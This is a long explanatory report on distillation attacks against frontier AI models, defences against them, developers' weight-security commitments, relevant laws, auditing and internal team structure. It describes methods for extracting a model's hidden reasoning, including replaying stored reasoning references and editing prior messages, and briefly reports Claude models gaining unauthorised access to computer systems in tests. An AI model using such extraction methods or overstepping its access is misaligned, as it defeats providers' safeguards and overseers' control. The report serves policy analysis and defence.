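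The Frontier Model Forum is most concerned about chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Training on these steps teaches the student model how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. Providers usually hide the full text of the steps, but a distiller can try to make the teacher model write them out. The distiller can also ask the teacher to criticise and improve another model's reasoning, or to grade answers and explain the grades.

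Other methods in the brief don't need the reasoning. A distiller can collect prompts and answers, or train a separate program to tell the student's answers from the teacher's and reward the student for answers the program mistakes for the teacher's. The brief lists four common targets: mathematics and science, coding and the use of software tools, work with images, and general reasoning. Every method has harmless uses, which makes detection difficult. The brief names no company, gives no figures and doesn't recommend particular defences. It is mainly useful as a common vocabulary for companies that want to compare what they see.

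### What carries over, and why safeguards don't

Distillation can transfer selected skills, but it can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Straits Times article carrying a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. The student model still needs broad training of its own.

Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its own research found distillation can help a student model reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected answers contain little about either subject. It attributes this to general reasoning ability, which helps with almost any task. If that is right, a provider can't remove the danger just by refusing questions about weapons.

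Like stolen weights, a distilled copy runs without the provider's monitoring and classifiers. The student model can learn the teacher's refusals only if its training examples include them, and a distiller who wants better code has no reason to collect refusals to help with a bioweapon. The student's developer can add its own safety training, but users can often remove it if the weights are open.

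### The companies' accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each accused others of distilling its models. Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google cited an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* by IAPS, an American think tank.

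Anthropic's September report accused seven Chinese companies and gave much larger numbers. All the figures below are Anthropic's own claims.

| Accused company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May–July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May–July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
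| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

The increase may partly reflect better detection, and not every exchange necessarily becomes training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their own models' output. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the answers for training. Some of those customers had unknowingly sent Anthropic confidential data, including passwords.

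Anthropic based its attribution of the February campaigns on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It says some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Such patterns are good evidence of who collected the answers, but weaker evidence of how they were used. Anthropic alleges more directly that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs.

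SenseTime also allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Resellers known as "transfer stations" give users access in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. Some resellers save the conversations without the users' knowledge and sell them to AI developers. Anthropic says MiniMax ran its own reseller through a shell company. Copying a model through purchased logs is hard to stop because the conversations can come from legitimate users, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The developer that buys the logs may never open an account.

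OpenAI made a more specific accusation on 30 September, which Ruberry (2026) covered for Semafor in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It reported related activity across more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. That article also relays a later report from anonymous sources that Moonshot and DeepSeek relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their newest models. No public technical evidence confirms that report.

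The US government has backed the general accusation. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. They said only that the Chinese state was "likely" aware of the campaigns.

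### Defences and their cost to honest users

Looking at one account at a time reveals little. At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts:

3,000,000 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 860 requests per account per day

That is one request every 100 seconds, which an automated coding tool could easily match. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on the same prompt. Resellers make this harder by mixing a distiller's requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic bans an account, another takes its place, so Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a network of accounts before acting.

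Identity checks make new accounts harder to obtain. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Honest customers who come under suspicion have to hand over personal documents to keep a service they already pay for. Checks are also less useful against stolen access keys, because the registered customer may be a real company that has done nothing wrong.

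Hiding the reasoning makes the answers less valuable to a distiller. Claude now shows customers only a summary of its internal reasoning. Anthropic's interface also returned a coded reference that let Claude retrieve its earlier reasoning later in a conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into text in new sessions. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new accounts on its programming interface from editing the messages that precede the reasoning, which is a common way to make the model reveal it. But a summary is less helpful to users trying to find out why an answer is wrong, and developers lose some freedom to rewrite earlier parts of a conversation.

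In the most troubling proposal, the three US agencies suggest that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. This could spoil the distillers' training data without prompting them to switch accounts. But if a provider with 10 million honest accounts wrongly suspected one in 10,000, it would secretly give worse answers to 1,000 innocent customers, who might rely on them for their work. The agencies recommend informing legitimate researchers, but a provider can't warn customers it has mistaken for distillers.

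IBTimes UK reports that, according to Anthropic, early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. Some of the activity may have moved to other models. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber skills and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. Anonymous sources likewise said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI.

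One company's defences can therefore increase the pressure on another, which gives rivals a reason to cooperate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced in April that they would share information through the Frontier Model Forum, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). Sharing warnings can help companies expose a network sooner, but if one company wrongly suspects an honest customer, the others may too.

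Withholding a model from the general public may be the most effective protection. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which were not publicly available. But withholding a model also denies it to nearly all honest users.

### The dispute over distillation

China rejects the accusations. Its embassy called the White House's accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and described the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. In talks with American officials in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitment.

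*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, who says the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder" to keep its lead. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months after the article. He is right that the technique is common, and the US agencies accept this. Distillation is not illegal in itself. The American companies mainly allege breaches of their service agreements, along with fake accounts and concealment, and showing that distillation is normal doesn't answer those allegations.

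American developers have also been accused of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on books and web pages without asking the people who wrote them. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that the developers face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations. This weakens their claim to have been treated unfairly, but it doesn't affect the argument about lost safeguards, because a student model without safeguards is equally dangerous whoever owned the training data. However, the companies making that argument have a commercial interest in it. Anthropic cites distillation as a reason to keep restricting chip sales to China, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

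Nobody outside the accused companies knows how much distillation explains their progress. Anthropic says their advances depend on it "in significant part", and the US agencies say DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the data it obtained this way. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) observes that the published figures don't measure distillation's contribution to China's AI sector. Those figures count the exchanges each company collected and don't measure how much its model improved. Anthropic also says that fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected can produce significant gains, so a large effect is plausible but unproven.

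The best test would be to train the same student model with and without the teacher's answers, but only the accused companies could do this with their own models. Anthropic's tighter defences might have provided a rough substitute. If Chinese models had stopped improving once less of Claude's reasoning was available, that would have suggested they depended heavily on it. Instead, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which soon caught up with Claude Fable 5.1. Moonshot may not have needed Claude, or, if the anonymous reports are right, it may have switched to GPT-6 Astra.

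## What developers have promised, what the law requires, and how well weights are protected now

Developers write most of the rules on how well they must protect their own weights. They publish these rules in frontier AI frameworks, which link a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the company will have in place. Anthropic issued its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the frameworks are a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

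### What five companies promised

The frameworks in this table have different dates, and developers revise them often. Anthropic alone issued five versions between February and July 2026.

| Framework | What calls for stronger security | Protection promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help with making chemical or biological weapons | At least its "ASL-3" protections, aimed at criminals and other non-state attackers |
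| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cyber operations or AI self-improvement | Security controls that outside auditors check regularly |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels" in several fields | RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on the capability |
| Meta, February 2025 | Significant help towards a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack | Access only for a core research team, with protection against hacking and exfiltration |
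| xAI, August 2025 | None; the promise covers its Grok models generally | Enough to stop a motivated non-state thief |

DeepMind's promises were the easiest to compare with RAND's levels. The company recommended SL2 for a model that could help with weapons of mass destruction or serious cyberattacks, SL3 for one that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it. These recommendations were for the whole field, and DeepMind said its own adoption of them might depend on what other developers did.

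Companies therefore set different levels of protection for the same capability. For models that could help with biological weapons, Anthropic aimed to stop organised criminals, while DeepMind's SL2 is meant to stop professionals who attack opportunistically. If two models offer similar help, a thief can go after the less protected one. Meta didn't specify a class of attacker in its promise, so it could keep the promise by stopping amateurs and still lose its weights to a criminal gang.

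### How Anthropic's standard changed

Anthropic's policy is the best documented of the five. Its first version defined each AI Safety Level (ASL) as a set of safeguards that a sufficiently capable model would require. GovAI notes that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

In October 2024 Anthropic described the security controls it planned for ASL-3, though it called the descriptions non-binding. Nobody would have permanent high-level access to the weights. An engineer who needed access would give a reason, confirm the request with a hardware key, get an employee's approval, and receive temporary access with only the necessary permissions. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights as a trap for intruders, buy staff computers directly from vetted manufacturers, and sweep its offices for listening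 devices.

Anthropic's version history (2026) shows that the company excluded more insiders from its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before activating the standard. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. A new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state.

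Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it meant the company no longer had to show that its controls were enough to stop some of the people best placed to steal the weights. An employee with access may need only a plausible reason to open the file, while an outsider has to break in first. Two-person approval and limits on outgoing data still make theft harder for these employees, because they apply to everyone.

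A company can fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of RAND's similarly named SL3, because SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal groups.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not required the standard, but Anthropic had prepared the protections because it expected that upcoming models might need them. The company later cited the activation as evidence that the standard was feasible.

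In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For weight security, the two differ a great deal:

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
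|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up top-level research | Ambitious security research projects, and complete logs of AI development | Roughly SL4, plus controls on the most privileged insiders |

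In the first row, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously. In the other two, it recommends a security level designed to protect against state attackers but does not commit to reaching it alone. It argues that the risk to the public depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI development moves, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

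That argument is more convincing for pausing than for security. A company that pauses loses its position, and rivals can cancel out much of the benefit. But if Anthropic has the strongest model, keeping its weights from a foreign state removes one way for that state to get such a model, even if every other developer is careless. This benefit shrinks when a rival with weaker defences has an equally good model. Strong security also costs money and slows research, so Anthropic's worry about falling behind partly applies.

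Anthropic has kept a conditional version of the promise to pause. If it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it covers the situation in which Anthropic has the least to lose by waiting.

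*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, anticipated that some people would be upset about the move away from hard commitments. It replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This is a fair correction to anyone who thought the old promise was unbreakable. But a promise that a company can withdraw still has some force, because withdrawing it attracts attention. The new policy gives outsiders fewer occasions to say that Anthropic broke its word.

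Anthropic's remaining duty is to report. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals that it grades in public but doesn't treat as hard commitments. By April 2026 it had launched the "moonshot" security projects the roadmap called for and had replaced the goal of starting them with more detailed goals. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If the report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep the safeguard as described or report any noteworthy change.

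### What SL4 would have to cover

Anthropic bases its security recommendations for the industry on the strongest plausible attackers that are not bound by a credible safety regime. Two developers under the same strict regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. The security a model needs could therefore fall if countries reached an agreement and rise again if the agreement failed. Data centres take years to build, so a developer that counted on an agreement could be left unprotected if the agreement collapsed.

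Under the recommendation for automated research, Anthropic also wants to ensure that stealing the weights would not make any group of users, including those backed by "top-tier states", significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. SL4 may not be enough for that. It is meant to withstand standard state operations, but the strongest states also run a few top-priority operations, and a model that could replace an AI company's whole research staff would be an obvious target for one of them. If RAND's levels are right, Anthropic's goal needs something closer to SL5.

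The recommendation is that insider controls should hold even against the chief executive and the most privileged engineers, so that no single person could override them. This is stricter than anything in Anthropic's own plan, which is to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour. The policy counts AI systems among the insiders to watch. This is a reasonable precaution, since Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

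### What Anthropic disclosed in August 2026

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to the summary of its weight-security appendix in rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the ASL-3 protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use chains of new zero-days. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard of protecting against those attackers.

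Anthropic's admission about its own defences is strong evidence, because a company has little reason to understate them. Its claim about everyone else is weaker evidence, because Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' systems and the claim makes its own position look normal.

The report lists ten controls. They include limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, and a rule that only approved programs may run. Staff need hardware keys and authorised devices, and those with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Sensitive operations work only from approved network locations. Anthropic also restricts where in the cloud it stores data, divides its network into separate parts, and monitors activity centrally for anomalies.

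These controls match much of what RAND recommended in 2024, but the list shows only that each control exists. Anthropic added caveats to six of the ten but removed the caveats from the public version without saying which controls had them. A reader can't tell whether two-person approval, for example, applies to every copy of the weights or some systems are still exempt.

Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect, because it is adding computers at several providers whose security varies and it thinks attackers are improving faster than defences. Its identity checks and defences against distillation make it harder to copy its models through the public interface, so some attackers who want a model without safeguards may try to steal the weights instead. Stronger distillation defences are therefore a reason to strengthen weight security too.

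rud.is also gives new details of the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an access key. They could reach the model for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and found that nobody had accessed weights.

So the response was fast, but the detection was slow. For a stolen access key, the difference matters less, because cancelling the key ends the access. For weights, the time before detection is what counts. If an intruder had been able to send out data unnoticed at 10 megabits per second for two weeks, the total would have been:

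14 days × 86,400 seconds × 10,000,000 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 1.5 terabytes

That is three-quarters of the two-terabyte model from the first section, or all of it if slightly compressed. The comparison is only illustrative, because the contractors used a vendor's systems and Anthropic presumably monitors its weights more closely.

Another disclosure shows that a company can be wrong about its own safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, people employed by outside vendors to give feedback on Claude used it without the classifiers that are supposed to block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers received no alerts. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had, it found no evidence of concerning misuse.

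Anthropic introduced these classifiers under the same ASL-3 standard as its protections for weights, though they have nothing to do with storing weights. For eleven months the company believed a required safeguard was working for this group of users when it wasn't. A similar mistake in an egress limit or an approval rule could also go unnoticed, even if the company was honest about its defences.

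### The *Financial Times* assessment

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment, according to Daily Sabah.

Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the White House National Security Council and has examined security at both companies, supported the assessment on the record. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), she told the newspaper that the two were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She said better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access, all of which could slow model development.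 Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies could do much more and should be required to.

Anthropic and OpenAI both responded to the *Financial Times*. Anthropic said it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that governments and companies needed to cooperate. The Greek news site Newsit also reports that Anthropic accepted that more investment was needed to counter advanced state threats. OpenAI called the security of its models a core priority and said it used several layers of protection, some of which rely on AI. In these outlets' reports, neither company claims to have reached a specific security level.

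*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic also disputed the description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The accounts in Newsit and the Free Press Journal don't mention this objection, so it needs some caution. If the objection is accurate, the precise rating is less reliable, because an assessor without inside access could miss either a defence that the company keeps secret or a gap that the company doesn't know about.

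"Just below SL3" is also a vague result. It could describe a company that lacked five of the 262 controls in the SL3 specification or one that lacked a hundred. Closing the gap might take weeks in the first case and most of RAND's six to twelve months in the second. The public accounts don't list the missing controls or indicate whether the assessors used that specification, which RAND had published only in August.

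The general finding about Anthropic doesn't depend much on the two unnamed people. Under Anthropic's own policy, ASL-3 doesn't cover sophisticated insiders, although SL3 should stop insiders, and the company's Risk Report places advanced state attackers out of scope. A reader of those documents would probably expect an assessment at or slightly below SL3. The public case about OpenAI depends more on the unnamed sources and on Rosen.

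Either company may still stop some state attempts to steal its weights, whether through luck, good staff or a control that belongs to a level above SL3. But neither can count on this, and a patient state can try again.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies most strictly to large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use cybersecurity practices to secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. "Unreleased" most naturally includes the weights of a closed model that customers can already use, because the developer has never released those weights.

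The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection. A developer chooses its own measures, publishes a description of them, and must then follow it. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but it can also discourage them from making ambitious ones. A developer that promised SL4 but reached only SL3 could be penalized, while one that promised SL2 and reached it would not.

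SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the requirement is least likely to cover the thefts that are hardest to detect. If an intelligence agency copied a model and used it quietly, the theft might never cause an injury that anyone could trace to it, and the developer would then have no duty under this provision to report it.

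New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It broadly follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

European law comes closer to requiring security. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The word "adequate" is vague, and a code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. A company that signs the code sets a security goal stating which attackers its defences should stop. These must include at least outside attackers without state backing, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects.

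The code then lists measures that developers can use, or match with equivalents, to help reach the goal. For example, a developer should keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, to help prevent forgotten copies from undermining central storage. It should also encrypt stored weights and look for signs of insider threats. Signatories have to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning of it. Unlike in California, they have to report it even if no one has been hurt.

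The code mentions insiders but doesn't specify how sophisticated an insider a company must be able to stop. A developer's security goal could cover careless staff and ordinary thieves but exclude an expert with access to the weights. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees these rules, would judge whether that is adequate for a particular model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

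The code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model is openly downloadable. This makes sense, since a thief would gain little from the weaker model. Open models are a few months behind the best closed ones on general tests, so many closed models could qualify for the exemption within a year of release. However, the lag differs between skills. A closed model with less general ability than an open one might still be better at finding flaws in browsers, for example, and a thief who wanted that skill would still want the model.

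Congress may replace the state laws with the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte that would turn the approach of SB 53 and RAISE into federal law. According to a provisional reading by the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, made without studying the full text, the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, add an emergency power to shut systems down, and permanently prevent states from enforcing their own rules. Only an under secretary in the Commerce Department could enforce the law, so nobody could act if that official chose not to. The bill also sets no maximum level of catastrophic risk, so developers would keep much of the freedom they have now.

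In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that dealt with weights directly, requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply with most of it. The licence requirement mainly governed where developers could send their weights. It could have reduced the number of places that needed guarding, but it would not have stopped a thief from breaking into one.

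The government can still restrict models without such a rule. In *AI #176 Part 2*, thezvi quotes 2026 reporting that the White House was using emergency powers to stall the most advanced models. The post also quotes a question to Sriram Krishnan, a departing adviser, about the White House's unilateral use of export controls. Krishnan said President Trump would never set up a formal licensing regime. These measures concern who may use a new model and don't set a security standard for its weights.

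### How outsiders could check

Neither the frameworks nor the laws settle how outsiders can find out whether a company's weights are secure. Publishing every detail of its security would help attackers, who could start with whichever server lacks a control. But if the company publishes only a list of measures, the public can't check whether they work.

Secrecy is more justified for some security details than for others. Good defences should work even against an attacker who knows their general design, so a company can usually disclose which attackers its defences should stop, when outsiders last tested them, and whether the testers reached the weights. It has better reasons to withhold alarm thresholds, the location of copies, and flaws it hasn't repaired. Anthropic's six redacted caveats could contain either kind of information, and only someone who has read them can tell which.

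Anthropic has several internal checks. At least 200 employees receive the final, unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. If someone reports the officer responsible for the policy, a board member must be among the recipients. These checks help when an employee knows of a problem and is willing to report it, so they would not have revealed the missing classifiers until someone noticed the problem.

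The outside checks are narrower. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were good. For example, a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its report on time without knowing whether a criminal group could steal Claude's weights.

A full external review of a Risk Report goes further, because a reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic sees nearly everything and publishes an opinion on the reasoning, the level of risk and the redactions. But Anthropic has to commission one only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the redactions are so extensive that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic's leaders, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body set up to oversee the company) decides whether the redactions are that extensive.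 The Trust can also request a review at any time.

Under this arrangement, Anthropic does not require a full review until a model reaches a very advanced capability, but weights are worth stealing well before then. A review that starts after the model exists may also come too late to change a data centre that took years to build.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes a broader system. Independent auditors would get deep, secure access to a developer's non-public information, test its safety and security claims, and assess its practices against standards. The public would see the conclusions without the sensitive details. The paper describes four assurance levels, from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and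 the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

Such an audit would address the objection Anthropic reportedly made to RAND's assessment, because the auditors would work inside the company. They could also answer narrower questions than whether the company is secure. For example, they could read the six caveats and say whether any of them undermines the control it applies to.

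The depth of the audit matters a great deal. Suppose a company fails five of the 262 SL3 controls, and an auditor with limited time checks 50 chosen at random. The chance that the auditor misses all five failures is:

(212 × 211 × 210 × 209 × 208) ÷ (262 × 261 × 260 × 259 × 258) ≈ 0.34

About one such audit in three would find nothing wrong. A good auditor would be more likely to find problems by starting with the controls closest to the weights and by trying to steal the weights. Even so, a clean result would be good evidence about the controls the auditor tested but weaker evidence about the rest. It would also soon be out of date, because developers keep adding data centres, tools and staff.

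Auditors also create risks. A firm that has inspected several developers knows their weaknesses, which makes it a valuable target for the same states. It could leave its working papers on the developers' machines, but its staff would still remember what they saw. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor also has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's conditions for external reviewers partly address this by excluding organisations whose revenue depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

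Defences against state attackers are the hardest to audit, because few private firms know what a leading intelligence agency can do. Free Press Journal reports that Rosen therefore wants more involvement from the US government, which has classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. Government testers would need access to some of the industry's most valuable systems, and a company with customers abroad might be reluctant to grant it.

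Some developers now accept outside scrutiny in principle. On the day of the *Financial Times* report, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for giving independent evaluators access to developers' internal systems so they could assess what models can do and how well safety measures work. If that access included the systems that hold the weights, evaluators could check the rating that the two unnamed people gave.

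## How security and safety teams divide the work inside AI companies

An evaluator with access to a developer's internal systems would deal with both security and safety staff. Anthropic splits its safety work between "Safeguards", which deals with people who use a model dangerously, and "Alignment", which deals with models that might cause harm on their own.

| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
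| Main question | Who could reach or change our systems and models without permission? | What harm could the model do, through its users or by itself? |
| Adversary | Hackers, spies, dishonest staff | People who misuse the model, and sometimes the model |
| Methods | Access controls, encryption, log analysis, investigations | Capability tests, training, classifiers, monitoring of use |
| Usual background | Software and security engineering | Machine learning, or expertise in a dangerous field |
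| Success | Attackers fail, or staff catch them early | Dangerous requests fail and legitimate ones succeed |
| Power to stop work | Can refuse or cut off access | Can advise against training or releasing a model |

Security and safety teams both test their defences by attacking them, but safety staff get more evidence about how well their defences work. Anthropic built a system that automatically searches for ways past its biological-weapons classifiers, and compared it with the outsiders it pays to do the same. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations of test question and classifier, and it needed one or two days where the outsiders had taken weeks or months. Safety staff can also study real attempts at misuse in the company's traffic, whereas security staff may never see the attempts that matter most, because capable spies try to leave no trace.

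Security teams therefore have to estimate much of what they can't observe. In a 2026 job post, *Staff+ Security Engineer, Risk Engineering*, Anthropic asks for someone who can make defensible estimates of how likely and how severe an ambiguous problem is. The methods include Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model of an uncertain event thousands of times with random inputs to show the range of possible losses. Anthropic wants the team to judge itself by decisions made and risk reduced, not by how busy it was.

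Neither group usually makes the final decision. The same post offers "a direct line to CISO-level decisions" (a CISO is a chief information security officer), but the engineer only recommends what to fix now, what to accept and what to postpone.

### One dangerous model, several departments

When a developer has trained a model that can help attackers break into company networks, safety staff test how far its abilities go. At OpenAI this has been the work of Preparedness, a team in the Safety Systems department that tracks catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) says the team combines capability tests, mitigations and internal red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses). Anthropic has a Frontier Red Team that studies new dangers. According to the company's *Voluntary commitments*, its Safeguards staff also test models with outside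 experts, and independent groups such as AISI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, run further tests.

Someone then has to decide what the model should refuse. An administrator who asks whether a known flaw affects her servers needs an answer. Someone who asks for working code to exploit that flaw on a named company's servers may be a criminal or a tester the company has hired. OpenAI's *Model Policy, Frontier Cyber Risk* (2026) describes the job of making these decisions. The person in this job writes rules precise enough for others to use in training the model and grading its answers, and studies cases where the model refused too much or helped too readily.

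The researcher in OpenAI's other post turns such rules into working protections for preventing misuse, detecting it, and acting against the people responsible. The researcher also has to weigh how much misuse each protection catches against delays, lost usefulness and users' privacy. Although the job concerns cybersecurity, OpenAI requires experience in deep learning and lists a background in cybersecurity only as "nice to have". For the policy post, which involves writing the rules, it asks instead for strong technical expertise in cybersecurity.

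Google DeepMind also treats cyber misuse as a safety problem. Its *AI Cybersecurity Team Lead, DeepMind* post is for the head of a "cyberattack safety team", which trains protections into the model and builds classifiers around it. The team also improves Gemini's skill at defending networks. The *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* post, in a team within Gemini Safety, involves similar work across several dangers. Google DeepMind expects that engineer to both build the protections and run the tests.

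Other staff protect the weights. Anthropic (2026) assigns this to its Security Engineering team, which designs the cryptographic protection of weights and training data. In another job post, Anthropic asks a Cloud Security manager to design controls for weights and customer data across several cloud providers. A programme manager coordinates the projects that Anthropic must finish to meet its security commitments under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

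Google DeepMind can rely on its parent company for much of this. Its *Security Lead, Agentic Red Team* post leaves conventional infrastructure protection to Google so that the team can concentrate on agents and models. The people who guard the machines holding Gemini's weights probably work in Google's wider security organisation.

If something goes wrong, the first responder depends on who caused it:

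- **An outside attacker.** A detection and response engineer at Anthropic leads the investigation of incidents that range from outside attacks to insider threats.
- **An employee.** OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* covers abuse of access and theft of intellectual property, and the holder gives evidence to the human resources and legal departments. Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator* analyses logs and interviews employees.
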